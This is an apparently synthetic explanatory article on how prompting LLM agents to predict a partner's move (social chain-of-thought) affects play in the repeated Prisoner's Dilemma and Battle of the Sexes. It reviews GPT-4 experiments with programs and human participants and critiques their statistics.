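# Prompting language-model agents to predict partners' moves in repeated games

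## Repeated games and how a language model plays them

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now act on their users' behalf, often dealing with the same people and other models many times. Researchers study these interactions with repeated games, in which the same players play a small game for several rounds and see the earlier moves. The approach comes from behavioural game theory, the part of economics that studies how people actually play rather than how a perfectly calculating player would.

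Some of this research changes only the prompt, keeping the game and the model fixed, to test whether a model cooperates better when it has to think about its partner before it moves. In some games, cooperating means choosing the same option as the partner, and in others it means passing up a gain that would come at the partner's expense. Much of the early evidence comes from one game of each kind. Akata, Schulz and colleagues had GPT-4 and four other models of its time play both games in *Playing repeated games with large language models* (2025).

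### Two games

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the game about passing up a gain, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. A payoff table lists what each player earns. The first number in each cell is Player 1's points, and the second is Player 2's.

| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 cooperates** | 8, 8 | 0, 10 |
| **Player 1 defects** | 10, 0 | 5, 5 |

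A player's best reply is the move that earns it the most, given what it expects the others to do. If Player 2 cooperates, Player 1 earns 8 by cooperating and 10 by defecting. If Player 2 defects, Player 1 earns 0 by cooperating and 5 by defecting. Defecting is therefore Player 1's best reply to either move, and the same is true for Player 2. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* defines a Nash equilibrium as a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player could earn more by changing strategy while the others keep theirs. Joint defection is the only Nash equilibrium of this table. It gives each player 5 points, although joint cooperation (both players cooperating in the same round) would give each 8.

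Repetition may not lead self-interested players to cooperate if they know when the game ends. In the experiments of Akata and colleagues, the players know that there will be ten rounds. A player who cares only about its own points defects in the tenth, because no round follows it. Both players can foresee this, so cooperating in round nine cannot secure cooperation in round ten, and they defect in round nine as well. The same reasoning applies to each earlier round, back to the first. Two players who follow it earn 50 points each over the game, while two who cooperate throughout earn 80 each. When the players do not know which round is the last, they cannot reason backward from it, and strategies that cooperate conditionally can do well.

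All of this assumes that the player wants the points. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, payoffs must represent everything a player cares about, so two players who valued each other's welfare enough would not be in a Prisoner's Dilemma, even if the table of points showed one. Experimenters can pay people for the points they earn, but a model gets nothing, and the standard prompt in these experiments states the points without telling the model to maximize them (Akata and colleagues added explicit goals only in a later check). A model that defects is therefore playing the equilibrium of the table it was shown, and whether that is a mistake depends on what one wanted from the model.

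The second game, the Battle of the Sexes, is about choosing the same option. In the traditional story, a couple wants to spend the evening together, but one prefers football and the other ballet. Some writers now call the game Bach or Stravinsky, including van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) in the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models*.

| | Player 2: football | Player 2: ballet |
|---|---|---|
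| **Player 1: football** | 10, 7 | 0, 0 |
| **Player 1: ballet** | 0, 0 | 7, 10 |

In the Battle of the Sexes, a player's best reply is to choose the same event as the partner, whether football or ballet. Both matching cells are therefore Nash equilibria, and the definition gives no reason to expect one over the other. For a prompt about the partner, the most important difference between the two games is that a correct forecast of the partner's next move determines the player's best move in the Battle of the Sexes but doesn't change it in a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma.

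In a third equilibrium, both players choose at random. Lau and Mui (2005), in *Using Turn Taking to Mitigate Conflict and Coordination Problems*, derive it for any pair of payoffs. With payoffs of 10 and 7, each player picks its own favourite with probability 10/17, or about 59%, because its partner then earns the same on average from either option. The two players fail to coordinate in slightly more than half of all rounds and earn about 4.1 points each per round, less than either would get by always giving in. People who play the game only once do about as badly, failing to coordinate in as many as 60% of attempts in earlier experiments mentioned in *Normative conflict and history dependence*.

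### Taking turns

When the game is repeated, the players can resolve this conflict by alternating between football and ballet. Over ten rounds, each player gets their preferred event five times and earns 5 × 10 + 5 × 7 = 85 points. Always going to football would produce the same total of 170 points, but split 100 to 70. The equal split gives both players a reason to take turns.

Lau and Mui recall that Luce and Raiffa, who introduced the game in 1957, suspected players would settle into alternation after some "preliminary jockeying". Alternation is also stable in the repeated game, because every round of the pattern falls on one of the two matching cells, and a player who deviates in any round gets 0 for that round. Akata and colleagues describe alternation as not a straightforward equilibrium, which is fair for a single round, or stage game, where there are no turns to take.

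Zhao (2021) reports that players who move round by round often alternate between the two equilibria. In *Learning to Alternate*, Arifovic and Ledyard (2018) had 20 pairs play 40 rounds of a version with payoffs of 15 and 9, in which players could choose either option or any number between them. By the end, 40% of the pairs were alternating, 30% had settled on one of the two equilibria, and 30% had done neither. The pairs that alternated started, on average, a little after round eight. When the researchers hid the partner's payoffs and made the payoff table lopsided, only 5% of pairs ended up alternating.

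By these numbers, turn-taking is the most frequent single outcome under favourable conditions, and people may need most of a ten-round game to find it, so the common description of it as the human solution needs qualifying. Arifovic and Ledyard also report that it typically starts when one player alternates from the first round, as if with the plan already in mind, and the other notices and joins in. A language model paired with a simple alternating program in the experiments faces a task close to the second player's.

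A commons dilemma extends the conflict of the Prisoner's Dilemma to a group that shares one stock, such as a fishery. Each member earns more by taking more, but if all of them do so, the stock collapses. GovSim, a simulation in which agents harvest a shared stock each month, is a commons dilemma.

### How a model plays

A language model takes in and produces text, so the game has to be put into writing. Akata and colleagues use a four-step procedure, which a short script carries out.

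1. The script turns the payoff table into sentences, one for each cell, that state what "you" and "the other player" win. The options are called Option F and Option J, because words like "defect" or "ballet" might steer the model by their associations.
2. It joins these rules to a record of the rounds so far and to a question asking which option the model chooses, and sends the whole text to the model. The second player gets the same game described from its own side.
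3. It reads off one answer. A model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. The script compares the probabilities of F and J and takes the higher.
4. It adds both choices and both scores to each player's record and goes back to the second step, until ten rounds are over.

In the base prompt, researchers give the model the rules and the history of play and ask it to choose a move, but not to predict its partner's move. They compare all other prompts with this one.

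A language model does not change between rounds. Van Duijn and colleagues describe it as a function without memory, which takes in a prompt and returns an answer while its weights (the numbers fixed by training) stay the same. If the model appears to learn that its partner alternates, it has found the pattern in a longer prompt. A change of wording can matter so much in this research because the prompt contains all the information the model has about this partner, and an added question about the partner becomes part of the prompt.

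Akata and colleagues set the models' temperature, which controls randomness, to 0, so the same prompt should produce the same letter each time. Repeating a match therefore adds little evidence, and altering the prompt is a more useful check. The team reordered the options, replaced the letters with X and Q or R and H, and replaced points with dollars or coins. The chosen letter is also weak evidence that a model thought about the game. Several smaller open models picked whichever option came first more than 95% of the time, and the researchers left them out of the main experiments. A model that must answer with a single token cannot write anything down before it moves.

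### Writing before moving, and thinking about others

Chain-of-thought prompting gets a model to write out intermediate steps before its final answer, either by showing it worked examples or by adding a sentence such as "Let's think step by step". Wei and colleagues introduced the method in 2022, and van Duijn and colleagues cite a rise in accuracy from 16% to 47% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems. The usual explanation is that a model produces one token at a time and can build on the steps it has already written when it produces the next.

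Akata and colleagues devised social chain-of-thought (SCoT), which adapts chain-of-thought prompting to games by having the model predict the partner's move in every round before choosing its own. SCoT belongs to a wider family of predict-then-act prompts. Mu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Theory of Mind for LLM-based Multi-Agent Coordination*, describe the family's common design as two stages: the model predicts what the partner will do, and the prediction is then added to the text from which the model picks an action.

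Such forecasts rely on what psychologists call theory of mind, the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and intentions to others and predict their actions from these. Researchers dispute whether language models have it. Models pass many of the tests that psychologists wrote for children, but the tests and their answers are widely available online, and small changes to a familiar story have sharply lowered the scores. Van Duijn and colleagues use a distinction from Riemer and colleagues that is more useful for games. Literal theory of mind is the ability to predict another player, and functional theory of mind is the ability to adapt one's own play to that prediction. In rock-paper-scissors, someone who notices that an opponent always plays rock will start to play paper, but a model may predict rock when asked and still keep playing scissors.

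If that is where models fail, it explains why a predict-then-act prompt might work. The prompt adds no information about the game or the partner. It can only elicit a forecast the model could already make, so that the forecast is available when the model chooses a move. A model that cannot forecast the partner's moves would gain nothing from the prompt, and might do worse by acting on a bad guess.

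Players can also differ in how far they carry such thinking, and Mu and colleagues define this depth as a player's order of reasoning. An order-0 player does not model its partner and treats it as part of the environment. An order-1 player assumes that its partner is order 0, predicts the partner's move on that assumption and plays the best reply. An order-2 player assumes that its partner is order 1, and so on.

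Higher-order reasoning about a partner does not always improve coordination. Suppose that an order-0 player in the Battle of the Sexes chooses its favourite event. An order-1 partner expects this and gives in, so the two meet. But two order-1 players each expect the other to insist, so both give in, and the football fan goes to the ballet while the ballet lover goes to the match. Mu and colleagues give the example of two drivers who meet head-on on a narrow road and both swerve to the same side. The order-1 reasoning is sound in itself, but it fails in these cases because the partner is reasoning in the same way.

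A predict-then-act prompt has the agent forecast its partner's next move, and that move shows whether the forecast was right. A universalization prompt has the agent consider what would happen if everyone acted as it does. This isn't a forecast, so the partner's move can't prove it wrong. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, defecting is the best reply within the round whatever the agent forecasts. Universalizing favours cooperating, because it compares only the outcomes in which both players make the same choice, and they get 8 points each if they cooperate and 5 each if they defect. In the Battle of the Sexes, the forecast determines the best reply, but the result of universalizing depends on how the agent describes its action. Player 1 gets 10 points if the description is "everyone goes to football", but both players get nothing if it is "everyone insists on their own favourite".

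## Predicting the partner first: GPT-4 in the Battle of the Sexes

In the Battle of the Sexes, a player who knows the partner's next move also knows the best reply. A player that keeps failing to coordinate therefore either cannot predict the partner's moves or does not act on its predictions. Akata and colleagues tested which was true of GPT-4, and the answer led them to the social chain-of-thought prompt. They posted the experiments as a preprint in May 2023, and *Nature Human Behaviour* published them in 2025. GPT-4 is long out of date, but later studies still use the prompt.

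The team came to this game through a wider survey of 144 two-player, two-option games, which they sorted into six families. For each game, they divided a model's score by the most it could have earned if its partner had always played to suit it. GPT-4 reached 99% in win–win games, which have an obvious best choice for both players, and 80% in biased games, the family that includes the Battle of the Sexes. This measure slightly understates performance in biased games, because two players who take turns perfectly earn 85 points each out of a possible 100 and so would score only 85%.

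### GPT-4 insists on football

In the main test, GPT-4 was player 1, which gets 10 points when both players choose football and 7 when both choose ballet. Its partner was a short program that alternated between the two. As a courtesy, the researchers had the program start with GPT-4's preferred option, football.

With the base prompt, GPT-4 chose football in all ten rounds. It matched the program in the five odd-numbered rounds but not in the five even-numbered ones, so the coordination rate (the share of rounds in which both players pick the same option) was 50%. GPT-4 earned 50 points and the program earned 35. If GPT-4 had matched the program in every round, each would have earned 85.

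Choosing football every time can make sense for a player that only counts how often its partner has picked each option. Such a player expects football to earn 10 points times the share of rounds in which its partner picked football, and ballet to earn 7 points times the share for ballet. Football therefore looks better whenever the partner has picked it in more than 7/17 of the rounds, or about 41%. The alternating program's share of football never falls below 50%, so this player picks football in every round. To predict when ballet is coming, it would have to use the order of its partner's moves.

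The result held up when the researchers changed the prompt. GPT-4 matched the program in 50% of rounds with every combination of option letters and units that they tried. It also failed to alternate when they presented the same game as a cooking competition or as a collaborative project. The researchers then shifted the payoffs step by step from favouring football to favouring ballet. GPT-4 still chose the same option throughout each game, but that option became ballet once ballet gave it the higher payoff, so its choice depended on the payoffs rather than a preference for one letter.

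According to the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models*, GPT-4 chooses its own preferred option on every round. This is true of its game with the alternating program, but GPT-4 was less rigid with some other partners. Against a program that always chose ballet, GPT-4 as player 1 chose football, its preferred option, in four rounds and ballet in the other six. The article gives the coordination rate and player 1's share of football choices for every pairing.

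GPT-4 did much worse as player 2, whose favourite is ballet. Paired with a program that always chose football, it never matched its partner in ten rounds, and both earned nothing. Choosing football too would have earned GPT-4 up to 70 points. Akata and colleagues write that GPT-4 plays well against agents that stick to one option, but their example is a partner that always chooses football when football is also GPT-4's favourite. A partner that never changes its move is about as easy to predict as possible, so GPT-4's trouble is not limited to partners that alternate.

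Some later models do not share it. *FAIRGAME* (2025) tested four models in a repeated Battle of the Sexes. Claude 3.5 came close to perfect coordination by the last rounds and GPT-4o reached a moderate level, while Llama 3.1 405B stayed largely uncoordinated. These results are averages over agents with different assigned personalities and over several languages, so they do not isolate each model's own tendency.

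Alternation has also become common, even habitual. In *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026), 91.5% of the agents running on a Qwen model switched options after every round, across four games. They did so even in Harmony, where cooperating is the best reply to anything the partner does and switching away from it only loses points. An agent may therefore alternate without responding to anything its partner does.

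### Forecasts that GPT-4 did not act on

Two further simulations tested whether GPT-4 could detect the alternating pattern. In one, GPT-4 again played the game with the same rules and history, but the researchers also asked it "Which option do you predict the other player will choose". Its predictions were correct from round five onward, after two full cycles of football then ballet.

In the other simulation, GPT-4 was an observer. The prompt presented the record of GPT-4's own match with the alternating program as a game between two other players, and GPT-4 had to predict Player 2's next move. This time its predictions were correct from round three, after Player 2 had chosen football once and ballet once.

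So GPT-4 could predict the ballet rounds but still chose football in them. This clearly illustrates the difference between literal theory of mind (predicting a partner) and functional theory of mind (adapting to the prediction). The observer's two-round advantage is weaker evidence, since it comes from one short sequence under each wording. GPT-4 may have read the record more accurately when it was not playing, but a small change in the prompt could also have produced the advantage.

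GPT-4 would have scored 71 points instead of 50 if it had chosen football until round four and then acted on the forecasts it made as a player. It would have matched the program in eight rounds, namely the first, the third and all six from the fifth to the tenth. With forecasts as good as the observer's, it would have failed to match the program only in round two and scored 78.

### From the forecast to the move

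Social chain-of-thought (SCoT) connects the forecast to the choice. In each round, the model goes through these steps:

1. It receives the rules of the game and the history of play, as in the base prompt, but with a question about which option the partner will choose next.
2. It answers with a forecast.
3. It receives the question about its own move, and now has to reason from the forecast. Akata and colleagues describe this as asking the model to imagine the possible actions and their outcomes before it decides.
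4. It names an option, which becomes its move. The history then grows by one round, and the procedure starts again with a new forecast.

In round six against the alternating program, the base prompt requires GPT-4 to answer with a single letter. To choose the best one, GPT-4 must find the pattern in five rounds of history, extend it by one step, look up the points each option would earn against ballet, and compare them, all before it writes anything. SCoT splits this into two steps. The first is to predict the partner's move, which requires only the pattern and which GPT-4 could already do. Once it has predicted ballet, GPT-4 only has to choose between 0 points for football and 7 for ballet.

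This is ordinary chain-of-thought prompting with the intermediate step chosen in advance. In the article's examples, that step is a one-letter forecast of the partner's next move. One letter can be enough because that move determines the best reply in this game.

Comparing SCoT with the base prompt does not show which part of the procedure improves play. SCoT asks for a forecast, but it also has the model consider the outcomes of its actions and gives it an extra step before it chooses. The model might improve because it has thought about its partner or because the prompt has directed it to the payoffs. Separating these explanations would require a control prompt that asks about the outcomes of each option without asking for a forecast, or one that asks for a forecast but leaves it out of the question about the move. The simulation in which GPT-4 forecast correctly as a player comes close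 to the second control, since it shows that being able to make the forecast is not enough.

Researchers have also used the name for procedures whose last step may differ. In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026) describe a version in which the model's forecast "was then used to select the corresponding rational choice". If a rule determines the choice from the forecast, the model can't repeat GPT-4's original problem of predicting correctly but then playing badly.

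### Eight rounds out of ten

With SCoT, GPT-4 as player 1 matched the alternating program in 80% of rounds and chose football in 70%. The program chose each option five times and GPT-4 chose ballet three times, so the eight matches must be five on football and three on ballet, which determines the score. Akata and colleagues report that GPT-4 alternated from round five onward, so the two mismatches were in rounds two and four.

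| | Alternating program | GPT-4, base prompt | GPT-4, SCoT |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Rounds 1, 3, 5, 7, 9** | football | football | football |
| **Rounds 2, 4** | ballet | football | football |
| **Rounds 6, 8, 10** | ballet | football | ballet |
| **Rounds matched** | | 5 | 8 |
| **GPT-4's points** | | 50 | 71 |
| **Program's points** | | 35 | 65 |

The 71 points are exactly what GPT-4 would have earned by acting on the forecasts it had made as a player. SCoT raised its play to the level those forecasts already allowed, but there is no sign that it improved the forecasts. The partner gained 30 points and GPT-4 gained 21, because all three extra matches were on the partner's preferred option.

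SCoT also helped GPT-4 coordinate with partners other than the alternating program. Akata and colleagues paired GPT-4 with nine partners: three fixed programs, four other models, and GPT-4 itself with and without SCoT. As player 1, GPT-4 matched the choices of five partners 30 or 40 percentage points more often with SCoT than with the base prompt. With the other four, it matched in every round under both prompts, so no improvement was possible.

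Those four perfect scores are weaker evidence of adaptation than they seem. When Llama 2 and text-davinci-002, an older OpenAI model, were player 2, their coordination rates matched those of the program that always chose football, whoever they played. A GPT-4 that insisted on football therefore coordinated with them every time without adapting.

### The same prompt for player 2

The results were different when GPT-4 was player 2 and the alternating program was player 1. The base prompt again produced a coordination rate of 50%, but with SCoT the rate fell to 30%.

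In this one pairing, both players earned less when GPT-4 was asked to predict its partner's move than with the base prompt. A match pays player 2 either 7 or 10 points, so GPT-4 earned between 21 and 30 points from three matches. With the base prompt, it earned 50 points from five matches if it chose ballet throughout. The program earned at most 30 points, down from 35 against the base version.

The payoffs cannot explain the difference between 80% and 30%, because the Battle of the Sexes is symmetric. If the players trade places and the two events trade names, the game is the same. In both tests the program opened with GPT-4's preferred event and then alternated, so a player that responded only to the payoffs and the pattern of play would have done equally well in both roles.

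The prompts do present football and ballet differently. In the article's sample prompts, football is Option J for both players, and Option J is named before Option F. SCoT seems to have made GPT-4 favour football before it had any previous rounds to consider. As player 1, it matched the always-football program in all ten rounds and the always-ballet program in nine, and its results as player 2 were identical. It most likely opened with football in both roles, including the one in which football is the partner's favourite. The base version shows no such tendency, as it stuck to football as player 1 and to ballet when it met the always-football program as player 2.

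When GPT-4 was player 2, opening with football explains one of its seven misses, because the program began with ballet. Some of the other six may have come from expecting the program to repeat its last move, a prediction that is always wrong against an alternating partner. But the same habit would have ruined GPT-4's results as player 1, so it can't be the full explanation. The observer simulation doesn't explain the misses either, because it tested only predictions of Player 2's moves, and the program was player 2 when SCoT succeeded.

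Against most other partners, SCoT helped GPT-4 a great deal as player 2. Its coordination rate with the always-football program rose from 0% to 100%, and its average over all nine partners rose from 43% to 90%. When GPT-4 was player 1, the average rose from 73% to 91%. These averages depend on which partners the researchers included, and six of the nine chose football in every round when they faced SCoT. Still, the results show that SCoT most dependably made GPT-4 go along with a partner that never changes its choice.

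### Who benefits from a player that predicts

Going along with the partner has a drawback. From the coordination rates, one can calculate how many points the three fixed programs earned playing with GPT-4, depending on its prompt and role.

| Partner's points when it... | Base GPT-4 as player 1 | Base GPT-4 as player 2 | SCoT as player 1 | SCoT as player 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **always chooses its own favourite** | 60 | 0 | 90 | 100 |
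| **always chooses GPT-4's favourite** | 70 | 70 | 70 | 63 |
| **alternates** | 35 | 35 | 65 | 21–30 |

The program that gave in scored best against the base version, while the one that insisted scored best against SCoT. Alternating scored worst of the three policies against SCoT in both roles, even though it splits the points fairly, partly because the game was short. Once GPT-4 as player 1 began matching the alternation, the alternating program averaged 8.5 points per round. Over a longer match, its total would overtake that of always giving in, which earned 7 points per round, but never that of insisting, which earned 10.

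Base GPT-4 insists on its preferred option, and it outscored SCoT in both roles. As player 2 it earned about 90 points and SCoT about 63, and as player 1 it earned 100 and SCoT 70. Giving way was still SCoT's best reply in each round, because holding out would have earned it nothing. But a partner who knows that a player always makes the best reply to the move it expects has good reason to appear unwilling to give way.

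Two SCoT players matched in all ten rounds, always on football. Player 1 earned 100 points and player 2 earned 70. This is the highest possible total, but also the most uneven split possible when players match in every round. Two base players matched in only six rounds. If all six were on ballet, as in the game against the always-ballet program, player 1 earned 42 points and player 2 earned 60. Even the lower-scoring SCoT player therefore earned more than either base player.

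The first round probably decided which player got the better deal. Two copies of a player that considered only the payoffs could not have matched in that round, because both would have chosen their own favourite or both would have chosen their partner's. The SCoT pair did match, so something else must have influenced their choices, such as the letter or the order of the options. From then on, each player correctly predicted that the other would choose football, which gave it a reason to choose football again.

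*Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (Kang, 2026) gives a theoretical account that fits this. Kang treats SCoT as myopic, meaning that the player forecasts one move and makes the best reply to it without planning further ahead. Kang proves that if such players learn to forecast each other accurately, an infinitely repeated game eventually settles close to a Nash equilibrium of the stage game. There is no reason to expect these players to reach equilibria that players sustain only for the sake of later rounds.

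Choosing football in every round fits this account. A myopic player can also follow a partner that alternates, because both players choosing ballet is also an equilibrium of the stage game. But it cannot easily start the alternation. A SCoT player that expects football would have to choose ballet and score nothing that round, with no guarantee that its partner would treat the move as a proposal to alternate.

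Alternation also fails if the players are out of step and neither adapts. When Akata and colleagues paired two copies of their alternating program, each opened with the other's favourite, so they made different choices in all ten rounds.

*The Coordination Gap* (2026) discusses a related game, the Battle of the Exes, in which two players earn points only if they choose different options and one option is worth more. As in the Battle of the Sexes, taking turns gives the players the highest total and equal shares. Hawkins and Goldstone found in 2016 that people took turns much more often when they could watch each other move toward a destination before committing. A SCoT player can only guess where its partner is heading, so if both players guess football, neither will ever find out that the other might have agreed to ballet.

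These results are also relevant to who would want to use the prompt. Suppose two people each send a GPT-4 agent to play for them, and each decides whether to give it SCoT. The first number in each cell is player 1's points.

| | Player 2 uses the base prompt | Player 2 uses SCoT |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 uses the base prompt** | 42, 60 | 100, 70 |
| **Player 1 uses SCoT** | 63, 90 | 100, 70 |

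Player 1's user never loses by adding SCoT. Player 2's user does better with it if player 1 has the base prompt (70 versus 60), but better without it if player 1 has SCoT (90 versus 70). Each user would like the other's agent to accommodate, so choosing the prompts creates another version of the conflict that SCoT was supposed to settle.

### One short game per pairing

These results come from very few games. Every rate in the two grids is a multiple of ten, as it would be if each pairing had played a single ten-round game. At temperature 0, a second game should just repeat the first.

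The grids suggest that GPT-4 was not so regular. As player 2 with the base prompt, it met four partners that chose football in all ten rounds: the always-football program, Llama 2, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003. If GPT-4 had answered the same prompt the same way each time, these four games would have been identical. Instead, it matched its partners in 0%, 0%, 10% and 60% of the rounds. Either GPT-4's answers varied even at temperature 0, or the prompts differed slightly. This 60-point spread is twice the improvement that SCoT brought against the alternating program.

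SCoT's results were more consistent. As player 2, it faced six partners that always chose football and matched them in every round. As player 1, it produced the same rates against base GPT-4 as against the always-ballet program. Several games therefore support the conclusion that SCoT makes GPT-4 yield to a partner that sticks to one option, but each coordination rate with the alternating program comes from a single game. If the 80% rate counts as evidence that the prompt teaches GPT-4 to take turns, the 30% rate deserves equal weight.

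There is stronger evidence for the failure that SCoT was meant to correct, since it recurred under every change of letters, units, story and payoffs. Akata and colleagues ran the larger test of SCoT by replacing the programs with 195 human players, who do not alternate on schedule and can adapt to GPT-4 in turn.

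## The same prompt with human partners

Akata and colleagues recruited 195 people through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay. Each person played both the Battle of the Sexes and the Prisoner's Dilemma with GPT-4, for a total of 390 games. They randomly assigned each participant to play both games with either the base prompt version of GPT-4 or the SCoT version.

Participants had to answer every question on a comprehension test correctly before playing ten rounds of each game, with the games in random order. They read in the instructions that they would have a different partner in each game, who might be a person or an artificial agent. Every partner was actually GPT-4, and the researchers reset its prompt between games so that the first game could not influence its play in the second. After each game, participants guessed whether their partner was human. The researchers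 told them the truth at the end.

Participants received £3 plus a penny per point, with a maximum of 100 points in each game, so the bonus could reach £2. They had 20 seconds for each choice, and the researchers excluded 21 people who missed this limit. The reported statistics fit 195 people after the exclusions, so about 216 probably took part. The main text doesn't give the number excluded from each group, which would matter if many more people had been excluded from the group playing one version of GPT-4 than from the other.

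### Reading the estimates

The article shows the group averages as bars in a figure, and the text gives only regression estimates. Each estimate is the difference between the SCoT group and the base group. The 95% interval is the range of differences that fit the data reasonably well, so if it includes zero, the prompt may have made no difference.

| Outcome | Estimate | 95% interval | Approximate meaning |
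|---|---|---|---|
| **Battle of the Sexes: participant's score** | 0.74 | 0.32 to 1.15 | 7 more points over ten rounds |
| **Battle of the Sexes: coordination** | 0.33 | 0.15 to 0.51 | from 50% of rounds to 58%, for example |
| **Prisoner's Dilemma: participant's score** | 0.10 | −0.31 to 0.51 | 1 more point over ten rounds, or no change |
| **Prisoner's Dilemma: joint cooperation** | 0.24 | 0.05 to 0.42 | from 30% of rounds to 35%, for example |
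| **Both games: guessing "human"** | 0.54 | misprinted (see below) | from 40% of guesses to 53%, for example |

Akata and colleagues describe the regression estimates in the last column as standardized, which would mean they are in standard deviations, a measure of how much participants differ from one another. But with 195 people in two roughly equal groups, the interval for a standardized difference in scores would extend about 0.28 to either side of the estimate, and the printed intervals extend about 0.41. The estimates make more sense as points per round, the unit the article's figure seems to use for scores. On that reading, SCoT earned participants about three quarters of a point more per round in the Battle of the Sexes, or seven pence over the whole game. The test statistic implies a difference of about 0.5 standard deviations, usually considered a medium-sized effect.

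The other three outcomes are yes-or-no, such as whether the players matched in a given round. Regressions on such outcomes normally estimate differences in the logarithm of the odds, where the odds are the number of times something happens for each time it doesn't. The widths of the printed intervals fit this reading for coordination and joint cooperation. On this reading, an estimate of 0.33 means that the odds are about 1.4 times as high, not that the rate is 33 percentage points higher. For illustration, if the base version coordinated with people in 50% of rounds, SCoT would do so in 58%, and if the base version did so in 70%, SCoT would reach 76%.

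### Coordinating or giving way

Participants may have scored more in the Battle of the Sexes because GPT-4 matched their choice more often or because it let them have their favourite option more often. The second explanation is plausible because SCoT made GPT-4 go along with programs and models that never changed their choice.

Each match gives the two players 17 points in total, whichever option they match on. The pair's total gain can therefore be roughly calculated from the estimated rise in coordination, and subtracting the participant's gain leaves GPT-4's.

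| Assumed coordination rate, base to SCoT | Pair's gain per round | Participant's gain | GPT-4's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| **50% to 58%** | 1.39 | 0.74 | 0.65 |
| **60% to 68%** | 1.29 | 0.74 | 0.55 |
| **70% to 76%** | 1.10 | 0.74 | 0.36 |

GPT-4 also gains points in all three rows, so SCoT did make it a better coordinator. If it had only switched from matching on its own favourite to matching on the participant's, it would have lost 3 points each time and the participant would have gained 3.

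GPT-4 may still have coordinated better by giving way. When a participant insists on their favourite, GPT-4 can match only by accepting it, and each such match earns the participant 10 points and GPT-4 only 7. If the extra matches came from taking turns, both would gain equally. The first row lies between these two patterns, the second is close to pure giving way, and in the third GPT-4 concedes even more. Which of these fits best depends on the raw coordination rates, and the interval for the participants' scores is wide enough to include either pattern.

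The main text doesn't report how many of the matches were on the participant's favourite or how often the pairs alternated, and both numbers would help to settle the question. It also doesn't specify whether GPT-4 was player 1 or player 2, although the role made a large difference in the SCoT games against the alternating program.

The difference matters because people don't always repay a partner who accommodates them. In an experiment by Wang, Song and colleagues (2026), *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly*, 1,152 people played Prisoner's Dilemmas, changing partners each round and exchanging messages before each choice. Participants cooperated with agents that had a "fair" persona about as often as with other people. They cooperated less with agents whose persona was to help them, even though these agents almost always cooperated. When participants estimated how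 others had treated the helpful agents, some expected exploitation and others expected cooperation in return.

Participants in Akata and colleagues' study had only ten rounds to discover that insisting on their favourite option would earn them more points against SCoT. People who played longer, or who knew about the prompt, might take a larger share of the points.

### More cooperation, the same scores

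In the Prisoner's Dilemma, where a correct forecast doesn't change the best reply within a round, SCoT made no detectable difference to participants' scores. The article reports a Bayes factor of 0.2 for this result, meaning the data are five times as likely if the groups don't differ as if they do.

Joint cooperation nevertheless rose slightly, which is compatible with the result for scores. Suppose it rose from 30% to 35% of rounds and the additional rounds would otherwise have been joint defections. Each player would earn 8 points instead of 5 in those rounds, an average gain of 0.15 points per round, which is well inside the interval for the scores. Participants would gain even less if, in some of those rounds, they would otherwise have defected while GPT-4 cooperated, because they would earn 8 points instead of 10.

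The evidence for the rise is probably weaker than its interval suggests. The interval is almost as narrow as it would be if all 1,950 yes-or-no observations were independent, but rounds in this game depend heavily on one another. In the tests against programs, base GPT-4 never cooperated again after a single defection, so one early defection could decide the rest of a game. An interval that fully allowed for this would be wider and might well include zero.

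Joint cooperation also requires both players to cooperate, so the estimate does not separate a change in GPT-4 from a change in the participants. People do react to how a partner plays. In *Evidence of spillovers from (non)cooperative human-bot to human-human interactions*, participants' odds of cooperating were about 2.5 times as high with a partner playing tit for tat (cooperating first, then copying the participant's last move) as with one that chose at random. With a partner that always defected, they were a little over half as high as with the random partner. If SCoT made GPT-4 only slightly slower to defect, participants may have contributed the rest of the increase.

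### Taking GPT-4 for a person

Participants more often believed they had played with a human when GPT-4 used SCoT. The publisher's proof of the article gives an estimate of 0.54 with an interval of 0.05 to 0.42, which must be wrong because it excludes the estimate. The interval's limits match those given for joint cooperation, so someone probably copied them by mistake. There seems to be no correction notice. The estimate and its test statistic (z = 8.31) imply an interval of about 0.41 to 0.67.

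Even that looks too precise. The participants made two guesses each, 390 in all. If 0.54 is a difference in log odds, like the estimates for coordination and joint cooperation, then 390 guesses can't give a margin of error below about 0.40. The analysis would produce the implied precision if it counted every guess ten times, once for each round of the game. The Bayes factors also suggest a more modest result. The Bayes factor is 17.6 for the guesses and 80.6 for the Battle of the Sexes scores, even though the test statistic for the guesses is more than twice as large. Counting each guess once would give an interval of roughly 0.14 to 0.94, which still excludes zero but leaves the size of the effect very uncertain.

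In Helmholtz Munich's press release *AI Meets Game Theory*, Elif Akata says that "human participants often couldn't tell they were playing with an AI". The experiment can't establish how well they could tell an AI from a human, because nobody in it played with a human. That would also require knowing how often people recognize a human partner in the same game.

In *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions* (Jones, Lombardi and colleagues, 2026), participants spent 50 rounds describing abstract figures to a partner, or picking out the figure that the partner described. With the standard instructions, 12% took GPT-5 for a human, but 59% did when the prompt told it to write short, humanlike descriptions. The prompted model still fell well short of human partners, whom 84% of participants paired with them correctly judged to be human. Without that comparison, the 59% could be read as showing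 that GPT-5 passed for human.

Participants in the Akata experiment had even less information, since they saw only their partner's choices. In *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues (2025) found that people could tell ChatGPT's decisions from those of humans only when written justifications came with them. The guesses in the Akata experiment may therefore reflect the better coordination itself, since a partner that adjusts its choices looks less like a simple program than one that picks its own favourite ten times in a row. Response time may also have been a clue, because SCoT prompts GPT-4 twice per round, which may have slowed its answers.

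### Other partners and other models

The researchers assigned the versions at random, so there is good evidence that the prompt caused the differences between the groups, at least for GPT-4 in ten-round games with strangers. The results don't show which part of the prompt was responsible.

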